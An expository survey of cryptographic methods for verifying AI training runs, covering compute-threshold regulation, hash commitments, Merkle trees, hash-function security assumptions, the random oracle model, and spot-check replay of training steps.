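# Cryptographic verification of AI training runs and the assumptions it rests on

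## What a verifier of training runs wants to know, and how commitments help

Cryptographic verification of AI training runs lets the developer of an AI model prove facts about the model's training to someone who has no reason to take the developer's word. These facts may concern how much computation the training used, which data went into it, or what procedure the developer followed. The developer is called the prover, and the party that checks its claims, such as a regulator, a rival company or a foreign government, is called the verifier. The verifier wants evidence, but the prover wants to keep its model, data and methods secret. Cryptographers have worked on such conflicts for decades, and the proposals for AI reuse their tools, especially hash functions and commitments.

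### The run and the claims about it

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on its weights, a list of numbers that in the largest models has hundreds of billions of entries. Training sets these numbers. It usually starts from random weights and then repeats one operation: take the current weights, a batch of training data and the optimiser state (running averages and similar quantities that the training algorithm carries over from earlier steps), and compute new weights and a new optimiser state. In symbols, step t is

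(Wₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁) = F(Wₜ, Sₜ, Bₜ)

where W stands for the weights, S for the optimiser state and B for the batch. F is the update rule, which includes the model's architecture and settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). The output of each step is an input to the next, so a run is a chain. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential design for monitoring such runs, puts its length at thousands or millions of steps.

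The chain is expensive to produce and bulky to store. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on 16,384 specialised chips, and its cost at between $60 million and $120 million. One copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. To repeat the whole run, a verifier would need a comparable data centre and budget. Checking a single link takes far less computation, because it needs only that step's inputs, its output and the rule F. Many proposals therefore require the prover to keep a training transcript, an ordered record of the initial weights, batches, settings and intermediate states.

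Shavit lists what a verifier might ask about the chain: the total compute; properties of the training data, such as whether a text dataset contains code for exploiting software flaws; training settings, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning; and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. Rules can combine these, so a regulator might allow heavy training on code only if the resulting model scores below some threshold on a hacking test.

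A developer that wants to stay under a compute limit has a reason to understate its compute use, so the verifier needs an upper bound. This is harder to establish than it looks, because it requires showing that no other compute went into the model. If the "random" initial weights came from an earlier, unreported run, every later step could be genuine and the reported total would still be too low. Claims that the training data excluded something are hard to establish for a similar reason. They become manageable once the prover has committed to a complete list of the batches, because the verifier can then ask about the items on a finite list. A further check must show that the run used that list and no other.

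The largest negative claim is that the prover carried out no other runs at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into verifying that declared uses of large-scale compute are as the developer described them and verifying that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Cryptographic protocols help mainly with declared uses, while ruling out undeclared ones also requires physical checks on chips, networks and buildings.

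### Who is asking, and what they rely on now

Regulators ask because some laws now attach duties to the amount of training compute. The main current example is the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) is as capable as the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". By the estimate above, Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that much. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it, though it may argue that the model poses no such risk. If the model is classified as posing systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

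The Commission's guidance uses compute in two other places. A figure of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. In both cases, the Commission depends on the developer for the number.

The 10²⁵ threshold still stands, though few people seem content with it. France and Germany pushed to raise it in 2025 (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can revise it alone, through a delegated act. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The amending law known as the AI Omnibus,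 in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but not those for the largest general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*). There has been no sign of a new threshold since. One may well come, because the Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews (2025, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). The exact figure matters less for verification, since a protocol that can establish a run's total compute would work with any threshold.

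The United States had a comparable rule, an executive order with a threshold of 10²⁶, until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both rules relied on self-reporting.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Misleading answers can bring fines, and if the answers fall short, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. The unit that would do so has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. More staff would only partly help, because testing a finished model shows what it can do but gives weak evidence about how much compute or which data produced it. Uuk (2026),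 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

States that sign a treaty would be in a weaker position than the Commission, because one government cannot use fines to make another be honest. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a counterexample, since it has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime.

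Buyers and scientists have less at stake but ask similar questions. A publisher that licenses a model may want proof that the developer did not train it on pirated books. A researcher who reads about a record test score will want to know whether the training data included the test questions.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function is a public function that maps data of any size to a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a US government standard, gives 256-bit digests, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the digest begins 185f8db3, and the rest has no visible relation to the first digest either. Anyone can compute a digest quickly. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share a digest, or recover an input from its digest unless they could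 have guessed the input. So if a developer publishes the digest of a dataset today and hands over a dataset next year, the verifier can check that it is the same one by hashing it and comparing the digests.

A digital signature ties a message to a sender. The signer publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message without the secret key. If a prover signs the digest of its dataset, it cannot later deny having sent that digest, but the signature is not evidence that the dataset is what the prover claims.

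A commitment is a short value that fixes data now and lets its owner reveal the data later. The standard comparison is a sealed envelope on a table. Two properties make it useful. It is binding if the owner cannot open it to two different values, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the value before the opening. A bare digest does well on the first and can fail on the second. Suppose a developer publishes the digest of its learning rate. A rival can hash every plausible learning rate in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to draw a long random string r and publish

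c = H(r ‖ m)

where m is the value, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". To open the commitment the developer reveals r and m, and the verifier recomputes c. The rival can no longer test guesses, since it would have to guess r as well.

For a whole dataset one such commitment is awkward, because opening it means revealing everything. A Merkle tree solves this. It is a tree of hashes whose single root commits to many items, any of which the owner can open separately. Take eight data batches, B1 to B8. The prover hashes each batch, then hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one digest remains:

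| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Batches | h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), … , h8 = H(B8) |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6), h78 = H(h7 ‖ h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78) |
| Root | R = H(h1234 ‖ h5678) |

The prover publishes only R. Later the verifier asks for batch 3, and the prover sends B3 with the digests h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes B3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, puts h12 in front of h34 to get h1234, and adds h5678 to get a root. If this root equals R, then B3 is the batch that the prover committed to, and it is third in the sequence, because the order in which the verifier joined the digests encodes the position. To pass off a different batch, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same digest somewhere along the path.

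The three digests take up 96 bytes. The path grows by one digest each time the number of batches doubles, so for about a million batches it has 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The verifier sees none of the other batches, but it does see h4, the digest of batch 4 alone. If batch 4 were guessable, the verifier could test guesses against h4. A careful designer therefore mixes a random string into each leaf, as in the single commitment above.

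A commitment prevents a prover from later changing its claim about which dataset it trained on. The prover can still commit to an invented dataset as easily as to a real one, or commit to one dataset and train on another.

### Commit, learn the challenge, open

Nearly all the protocols follow the same basic steps. The prover commits to a record of the run and only then learns the challenge, a random choice of the places the verifier will inspect. The prover opens the commitment at those places, and the verifier checks the opened values against the commitment and the rule F.

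The prover must commit to the run before it learns which steps the verifier will check. If it knew in advance that the verifier would check steps 412 and 9,077, it could compute those two honestly and invent the rest. Once the commitment fixes every step, a cheating prover has to choose which steps to fake before it knows which will be checked. The verifier can also commit to its random seed beforehand, which protects the prover because the verifier cannot then steer the inspection towards the batches it most wants to read.

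The 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues follows this outline closely. Before training, the prover publishes one hash that covers a description of the architecture, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights. At every training step it publishes Merkle roots of selected intermediate results and links them into a chain of hashes. The verifier signs the end of that chain, which fixes it, and only then reveals the seed that determines the audit. For each challenged step, the prover loads its stored weights, repeats the computation and gives the intermediate values to a proof system. A path check ties each value to a published root, and a second check tests whether the arithmetic between the values is right. The verifier receives only the proof, not the values, so the values stay private.

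In Shavit's earlier design, the first commitment comes from the chips. Their firmware occasionally logs a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the prover must produce a matching training transcript for each snapshot. The two sides then check, without exposing the contents, that retraining from this transcript would have produced the snapshot.

Cryptographers judge such protocols by two guarantees. Completeness means the verifier accepts an honest prover. Soundness means the verifier rejects a false claim except with a stated small probability, whatever strategy the prover follows. Most practical protocols are sound only against provers with realistic computing power, since a prover with unlimited power could find two inputs with the same digest and open the same commitment to either one.

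The soundness of random checks depends on how many steps are false. If a fraction f of the steps in a committed record is false and the verifier checks k steps, each chosen at random, it misses every false step with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. With one false step in a hundred, 300 checks miss every false step about 5 percent of the time. With a single false step in a million, they miss it more than 99.9 percent of the time. Passing 300 checks is therefore good evidence that at least 99 percent of the steps are genuine, but very weak evidence that all of them are. This matters in a chain, where one false step is enough to splice in weights from somewhere else.

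Completeness can fail as well. Standard training on graphics chips does not give exactly the same result twice, because the chips add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. An honest prover that repeats a step may therefore fail to match its own record. The designer can force the chips to run deterministically, which slows training, or let the verifier tolerate small differences, which could let a dishonest prover make small changes undetected.

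### What the prover can do

The prover in these protocols is a well-funded organisation that owns the data centre and writes the software running in it. It can falsify any log that its software produces, and it can choose its training data with the audit in mind. Shavit wants his system to hold up against government hacking groups that attack hardware, software and the supply chain, and Baker and colleagues aim for verification that works against states determined to conceal a violation.

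Shavit narrows the threat by assuming that the prover is a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. This is plausible for a regulated company, and it means that even an imperfect chance of detection deters violations if the penalty is heavy enough. It is less plausible for a state that has decided to leave an agreement and no longer cares who knows. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier can still presume a violation from open refusal, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

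Control of the software also lets the prover fabricate a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never took place on its cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues observe that this is possible if every commitment comes from the prover. No hash function can prevent it, so they add an outside device that records the traffic between the machines.

### How ready the methods are

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the broadest survey of the policy options in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately make several pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they consider workable would need narrow-purpose verification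 hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, vetted by all parties, that can run computations on secret material.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but put more emphasis on what is missing. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use devices attached from outside (network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power use), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). The layers that rely on people could start soonest. They judge that the technical layers "will likely be circumventable" until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The agreement between the two reports is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Miles Brundage is an author of both.

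Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the most optimistic timetable. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months and a cycle of six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. They designed the system themselves, and their estimate covers only the first, general phase of training for one common type of model. They also list thirteen unsolved problems.

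## What security proofs assume about hash functions

A prover's commitments, Merkle trees and chained records are only as secure as the hash function they use. Cryptographers usually prove such a protocol secure by assuming that the hash function has some property, for instance that nobody can find two inputs with the same digest, rather than by analyzing a specific function such as SHA-256. Some parts of a training-verification protocol need only properties that cryptographers have studied for decades and that good hash functions probably have. Other parts need the function to act as a source of fresh randomness, which no real hash function can fully do.

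### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US standards agency, lists the properties that an approved hash function should have:

- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that hashes to it. If a developer has published the digest of its finished weights, an outsider who never trained the model cannot produce a file that passes for them.
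- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest. If a publisher licenses a corpus to a developer and gives the regulator its digest, the developer cannot later substitute another corpus that matches.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a digest. This matters when a developer assembles its own dataset and prepares two versions before it commits, one with pirated books and one without. If both had the same digest, the developer could train on the first and show inspectors the second.

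A second preimage is harder to find than a collision because the attacker can vary only one file. In the licensing example, the developer has to match a digest that someone else fixed, whereas a developer that writes both files can adjust both until their digests match. Provers mostly write their own records, so collision resistance is usually the property that matters.

A second preimage and the original input together form a collision, so collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance under some definitions, though not all. *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) gives seven formal definitions of hash-function security properties. Three are versions of second-preimage resistance, and collision resistance implies only two of those three.

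Every fixed hash function has collisions. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) mentions SHA-256 on 257-bit inputs, where there are twice as many inputs as digests, so some inputs must share a digest. A short program that prints such a pair therefore exists, although nobody knows how to write it. To rule out this program, theorists define collision resistance for a large family of functions, from which a random key selects one after the attacker has settled on a program. SHA-256 has no such key, so a theorem about families applies to it only by analogy, though few cryptographers worry about this.

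Rogaway and Shrimpton also showed that collision resistance guarantees preimage resistance, up to a tiny error (2⁻²⁵⁶ for 512-bit inputs and 256-bit digests), when inputs are random and much longer than the digest. This qualifies the common warning that collision resistance guarantees nothing about preimages. The guarantee doesn't cover the settings of a training run, because they aren't random.

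### What brute force costs

An attacker with enough guesses can break even a flawless hash function. An n-bit digest has 2ⁿ possible values. If digests behave like random numbers, each new input matches a given digest with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so an attacker needs about 2ⁿ attempts to find a preimage or a second preimage.

Collisions are much cheaper, because any two of the attacker's own digests will do. An attacker who hashes q inputs has q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. As long as the result is small, the chance of a collision is therefore about

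q² / 2ⁿ⁺¹

The chance of a collision among the hashes of q different inputs becomes substantial once q is near 2^(n/2), where n is the length of the hash in bits. This limit is called the birthday bound, after the puzzle about shared birthdays. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, which is enough for a slightly better than even chance that two of them share a birthday.

For a 256-bit digest, finding a preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ hash computations, and finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if one hash took only a single arithmetic operation (it takes far more), the collision search would require as much computation as nine trillion training runs of Llama 3.1 405B. An attacker who computed 2⁸⁰ hashes would find a collision with probability 2⁻⁹⁷.

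Cryptographers call the exponent the strength in bits, so SHA-256 has 128 bits of collision resistance. Dang's *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (2012) advises rating a hash function by the weakest property that the application needs. (NIST has decided to withdraw the guide and has moved its explanatory material to the *Hash Functions* page.) For example, if a designer saves space by keeping only the first 96 bits of a SHA-256 digest, finding a preimage still takes about 2⁹⁶ hash computations, but finding a collision takes only about 2⁴⁸. A graphics chip that computes ten billion digests a second can do that in about eight hours.

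SHA-256's second-preimage resistance weakens slightly for very long inputs. NIST gives it as 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the input. A single 810-gigabyte file, the size of Llama's weights, has about 2³⁴ blocks, which leaves 222 bits. That is still far more than SHA-256's 128 bits of collision resistance, so the loss hardly matters here.

All these figures are upper limits, since a flaw in a particular function can reduce the computation an attack needs. For example, SHA-1's 160-bit digest should have given it 80 bits of collision resistance, but NIST rates it below that.

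### Binding and hiding

Cryptographers define the two properties of a commitment as games that an attacker tries to win. Rotem's Stanford lecture notes, *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (2023), give the standard definitions.

In the binding game, the attacker produces one commitment c and two openings, (m₀, r₀) and (m₁, r₁), where m₀ and m₁ are different messages and r₀ and r₁ are random strings. The attacker wins if both openings are valid for c. The scheme is binding if every efficient attacker has a negligible probability of winning, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. The parameter λ is the length of the random string, typically 128 or 256 bits.

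In the hiding game, the attacker chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁. A referee tosses a fair coin to pick one, commits to it and gives the attacker the commitment. The attacker then guesses which message was picked. The scheme is hiding if every efficient attacker guesses correctly with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount. This standard is strict because the attacker may already know everything about the committed data except which of two versions it is.

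Two parties who distrust each other need both properties to choose an audit seed together. The verifier commits to a random string, the prover replies with its own random string, the verifier opens its commitment, and they combine the two strings bit by bit. Hiding prevents the prover from fitting its string to the verifier's, and binding prevents the verifier from changing its string after seeing the prover's. The verifier still learns the result first and can refuse to open its commitment, so the parties must agree in advance on what happens if it refuses.

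Binding follows from collision resistance. If c = H(r ‖ m) is a commitment with a random string r of fixed length, opening c to two different messages requires two different inputs with the same digest, which is a collision. Similarly, opening one position in a Merkle tree to two different batches requires a collision somewhere along the path. *VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for checking the outputs of models that strangers run, states this as a lemma and assumes only a collision-resistant hash.

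Collision resistance does not guarantee hiding. Halevi and Micali's *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* calls the plain digest H(m) a "false solution" because the receiver can test guesses against it, as in the earlier learning rate example. Even a whole configuration file can be recovered this way if it was hashed without a salt (a random string). A rival that considers 200 learning rates, 50 batch sizes, 100 depths and 100 widths plausible has 100 million candidates, and a laptop that computes ten million digests a second can test them all in ten seconds.

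Datasets can be guessable too. If a developer trained on an unmodified public dataset, anyone can hash the public copy and compare the result with the commitment. The risk grows when the commitment covers small items. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proposal for proving how a developer adapted an existing model, commits to the data through digests of individual examples. A publisher that sees unsalted digests of this kind can hash pages of its own books and learn which ones the developer used, even though the developer was relying on the commitment to keep this secret.

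A random string defeats this kind of guessing. Teaching slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, accordingly describe the salted hash as hiding. Halevi and Micali point out that collision resistance alone still does not guarantee it, because a collision-resistant function may leak part of its input. For example, define

H′(x) = H(x) ‖ (the last 64 bits of x)

Any collision in H′ is also a collision in H, so H′ is at least as collision-resistant as H. But the commitment H′(r ‖ m) reveals the last 64 bits of m.

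Halevi and Micali's commitment scheme needs only collision resistance. The sender hashes the message m with H to get a short digest s, then picks a random string x about six times as long as s and a random function h from a simple family such that h(x) = s. The sender publishes H(x) and h, and later opens the commitment by revealing x and m. Because x is much longer than H(x), most of x remains unknown, and h spreads that uncertainty almost evenly over the possible values of s. The commitment therefore hides the message even from a receiver with unlimited computing power, who gains at most an exponentially small advantage.

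No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If a commitment hides its content even from a receiver with unlimited computing power, it must be compatible with more than one message, and a sender with the same power could find a second opening. For training records, it may be wiser to make hiding the stronger property, because hiding has to last as long as the data is worth stealing, and new attacks may appear in that time, while binding has to last only until the prover opens the commitment.

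### The random oracle model

Designers often use the simpler commitment H(r ‖ m) anyway and justify it in the random oracle model. This model replaces the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary party that holds a function chosen uniformly at random from all functions with the right input and output lengths. Everyone, including the attacker, can send it inputs and receive the outputs. Each new input gets an independent, uniformly random output, and a repeated input gets the same output as before.

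Hiding now has a short proof, which Rotem gives in full. Unless the attacker queries the oracle on an input containing the right r, the commitment is a random number unrelated to either message. After q queries, the attacker has hit the right r with probability at most q/(2^λ − q). With λ = 256 and 2⁸⁰ queries, this is about 2⁻¹⁷⁶. Rotem's bound for binding is (q² + 1)/2^λ, or about 2⁻⁹⁶ for the same numbers. It is weaker because it is the birthday bound again.

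The random oracle model assumes more than collision resistance. For spot checks, the most important additional property is unpredictability, meaning that nobody knows anything about an output before querying the function for it. Collision resistance does not guarantee this. Appending 128 zeros to every digest of a good hash function produces a function that is still collision-resistant, but a protocol that used those last bits to choose which step to inspect would choose the same step every time. *VeriLLM* therefore has a separate lemma on the unpredictability of its checks, which models the hash as a random oracle. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol in which a committee audits randomly chosen intervals of a training run, also lists binding commitments and unpredictable audit selection as separate assumptions.

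The random oracle model also lets the cryptographer inspect, within a proof, every query the attacker makes to the oracle. If a cheating prover posts a Merkle root, the cryptographer can search those queries for the data beneath it and so show that the prover must have had that data. In practice, a prover computes SHA-256 on its own machines, where nobody observes the inputs.

Finally, the oracle is programmable, meaning that the cryptographer may choose its answers as long as they look random. Cryptographers use this to show that a proof is zero-knowledge, which means it convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. They usually describe a simulator that produces convincing transcripts without knowing the secret. The simulator picks a challenge it can answer and then sets the oracle to return that challenge. Nobody can do this with SHA-256, since its published code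 determines every output.

### Secure with an oracle, broken with any real function

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. The constructions work because a real hash function has a short description, its code, and a random oracle does not.

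An ordinary, secure signature scheme can be modified so that, before signing a message, the signer treats the message as a computer program, runs it with the message itself as input, and compares the output with the message's hash. If the two match, the signer reveals its secret key. With a random oracle, this rule is harmless, because no program an attacker can write will output the oracle's answer, except by an extremely unlikely guess. With SHA-256, the attacker can request a signature on the code of SHA-256. The program's output then equals the hash, so the signer reveals the key. Switching to SHA-3 does not help, because the attacker can send the code of SHA-3 instead.

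The simple version has a technical flaw because the signer would have to run arbitrary programs, and no fixed time limit of the usual kind is long enough for every possible hash function. Canetti and colleagues fixed this by letting the attacker attach a short proof of the program's output, which the signer can check quickly. They used a proof technique from the cryptographer Silvio Micali, whose work is an ancestor of the proof systems now proposed for AI training.

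The construction draws on a more general result. Ideally, a hash function H would be "correlation intractable", meaning that nobody can find an input x for which x and H(x) satisfy a relation that is rare for random functions. Canetti and colleagues proved that no family of functions achieves this for all such relations. Their counterexample is the relation "y is the output of the function described by x on input x". The proof requires the function's description to be shorter than its input and output together, so a function with a very long description might still be safe for short inputs.

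Defenders of the random oracle model reply that nobody would build such a signature scheme. Canetti and colleagues call their schemes "unnatural" and do not claim that any published scheme is insecure. They disagreed about what their result implied, so they wrote three separate conclusions. Canetti judged the model a bad abstraction, because a small change turns practically any secure scheme into one that is equally secure in the model but broken in reality. Goldreich thought the model was useful as a sanity check to weed out bad designs, but recommended leaving proofs that rely on it out of publications for the time being because readers misunderstood them. Halevi called the model a very useful engineering tool and preferred standards with such proofs to standards without them.

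Practitioners have mostly sided with Halevi. *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* (2020) notes that several counterexamples are known, but that standards have long included schemes that rely on the model, such as RSA-OAEP, a method for encrypting short messages. In 2023 Rotem wrote that there had still been no attacks on natural schemes with a proof in the model. An attacker would have to discover something non-trivial about the particular hash function, which the designer could then replace.

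This is good evidence for salted commitments and signatures, but weaker evidence for some of the systems proposed for AI training. A zkVM, which proves that ordinary programs were executed correctly, has to accept programs from outside, and such a program can contain the same hash function that the proof system uses. The signature scheme above looked absurd because it ran someone else's program, but a zkVM does this routinely. Cryptographers have since used a similar approach to attack a proof system that nobody had designed to fail.

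### Length extension

A hash function can have all the resistance properties and still be easy to tell apart from a random oracle. SHA-256 cuts its input into blocks and processes them in order, updating an internal state after each one. The state after the last block is the digest. Anyone who has the digest can therefore continue the computation from there. Given H(x) and the length of x, an attacker can compute

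H(x ‖ p ‖ s)

for any s without knowing x, where p is the padding that SHA-256 adds at the end of x. This is called length extension. Cheval, Cremers and colleagues (2023), in *Hash Gone Bad*, compare seven widely used hash functions and list SHA3-256 as the only one that does not allow it.

Length extension is a problem when a secret comes first in the hash input. Suppose a logging device authenticates each log by publishing H(key ‖ log). An attacker who sees this value can add entries to the log and compute a valid value for the longer version without the key. Cheval and colleagues cite the photo site Flickr, which was vulnerable to this type of attack in 2009. The standard remedy is HMAC, which combines a key with a hash function in a way that prevents length extension.

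The commitment H(r ‖ m) has a milder form of the problem. A rival can extend a developer's commitment to cover a longer message, publish the result as its own, and open it once the developer reveals r and m. This breaks neither binding nor hiding, and a strict file format would probably expose the padding in the middle of the message. But the attack would be impossible if H were a random oracle, so relying on a proof in that model can give a false sense of security.

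Length extension also makes collisions more useful. As Cheval and colleagues note, if H(x) = H(y), then H(x ‖ s) = H(y ‖ s) for every s. Strictly, this requires x and y to end at the same point in the block structure. If a prover hashed its whole training record as one long stream, a single collision near the beginning would let the final hash match two different histories, however much the prover added later.

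### Domain separation

A digest does not show what kind of data was hashed, so some attacks need no collision. In the eight-batch Merkle tree described earlier, h12 is the hash of h1 ‖ h2. A prover could claim that the tree has only four items and that the first is the 64-byte string h1 ‖ h2. Every hash would verify, because the input to H is the same in both cases.

Domain separation marks each hash input with its purpose, so that an input meant for one use can't be mistaken for an input meant for another. A designer might put a 0 in front of every batch and a 1 in front of every pair of digests. NIST has standardised cSHAKE, a variant of SHA-3 that designers can customise for each use so that different uses give unrelated outputs. A protocol may use the same hash function for commitments and for choosing audit positions, while its proof treats these as two independent random oracles. Labelling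 the inputs brings the protocol closer to what the proof assumes.

Joining several values has a similar pitfall, since "12" followed by "3" gives the same string as "1" followed by "23". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid it in their opening commitment,

H(H(architecture) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(initial weights))

because each of the three parts is a digest of known length.

### Which uses need which property

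In training verification, the prover usually chooses the data it later has to account for. This applies to datasets, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights during training) and step chains, in which each record commits to what came before. *Training Witnesses* (2026) ties the first record to the initial weights, the optimiser state and a one-time value, then checks that the state after each step matches the state before the next. A prover that writes the entire chain could prepare a collision, whereas an outsider altering an honest prover's chain would need a second preimage.

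*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that a verifier can later demand the original data. Although the device computes the digests, the prover's machines choose what to send, so a prover that could find collisions might send one message and later present another with the same digest. The verifier could also try to guess short, predictable messages from their digests, which is a reason to hash many packets together.

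Security proofs demand the most of a hash function when the protocol computes challenges by hashing the prover's own commitments. If the verifier instead draws the audit seed and reveals it only after the prover has committed, as in the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the audit selection does not depend on the hash function behaving randomly. The table gives the weakest property that protects each use against a cheating prover, and what more the prover needs to keep its data secret.

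| Use of the hash | What a cheating prover would try | Weakest property that prevents it | Needed for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset root | Open the root to a different dataset | Collision resistance (second-preimage resistance if someone else fixed the dataset) | A random string in each leaf, and a hash that leaks nothing about salted inputs |
| Checkpoint commitment | Open one commitment to two sets of weights | Collision resistance | The same, especially for initial weights that a rival could regenerate from a guessable seed |
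| Step chain | Replace an early record and keep the later digests | Collision resistance | Hiding commitments inside each record |
| Challenge derived by hashing | Predict or steer which steps the verifier will check | Unpredictability, usually modelled with a random oracle | Nothing further if the inputs are already public |
| Traffic tag | Send one message and later present another | Collision resistance | A random string, or groups of packets too varied to guess |

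## Recording a training run and replaying parts of it

To test whether a committed training record is genuine, a verifier can load the recorded state before a step, repeat the step, and compare the result with the recorded state after it. In most protocols, the verifier replays only a random sample of steps. Because graphics chips (GPUs) often give slightly different results for the same calculation, the verifier needs a way to distinguish hardware variation from cheating.

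### Early designs

Berghoff, of Germany's federal IT security agency, described the basic design in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020). The prover saves checkpoints of the weights, builds a hash tree over the checkpoints, the training rule, the hashes of the data and the order in which it used the data, and signs the root. The verifier later picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and retrains from one to the next.

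Berghoff also found a weakness that random sampling does not remove. The prover can lie about the recorded number of steps between two checkpoints and put a very large amount of undeclared training into that interval. The verifier will find out only by replaying it. A spot check therefore limits how many intervals are false, but not how much training a false interval contains.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, gave the idea its best-known form. Their proof has four parts: information about the model's state during training (chiefly its weights), the data points that led to each state, signatures of those data points, and auxiliary information such as the architecture and settings. The verifier does not expect an exact match. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) restates the definition, a log is valid if every recorded step satisfies

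d(Wₜ₊₁, F(Wₜ, Bₜ)) ≤ ε

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and ε is a tolerance.

*Proof-of-Learning* was meant for ownership disputes and outsourced training, so it only had to resist forgers who spend less computation than the original run. This makes sense against a thief, who gains little from stealing a model if a convincing proof takes as much computation as training one. But a developer that wants to hide a dataset from a regulator has already paid for the run and may be willing to pay for more computation to produce a false record.

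### Checking which data the model saw

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this stronger adversary and calls the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. The prover hands over its full training transcript, and the verifier must be able to reject a false dataset even if the prover used as much computation as is feasible to forge it.

One danger is a second transcript that is internally correct. A prover might choose convenient "random" initial weights, or construct data that pushes the weights where it wants them, so that an honest replay of the false transcript ends at the real model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues take away the prover's choice of initial weights and data order. Both come from a seed that depends on the whole dataset:

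s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the data points, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of one data point gives the prover new initial weights and a new data order. So when the prover chooses its data, it does not know what the weights will be when training reaches a given data point. The seed also stops the prover from hiding an unreported earlier run in its initial weights.

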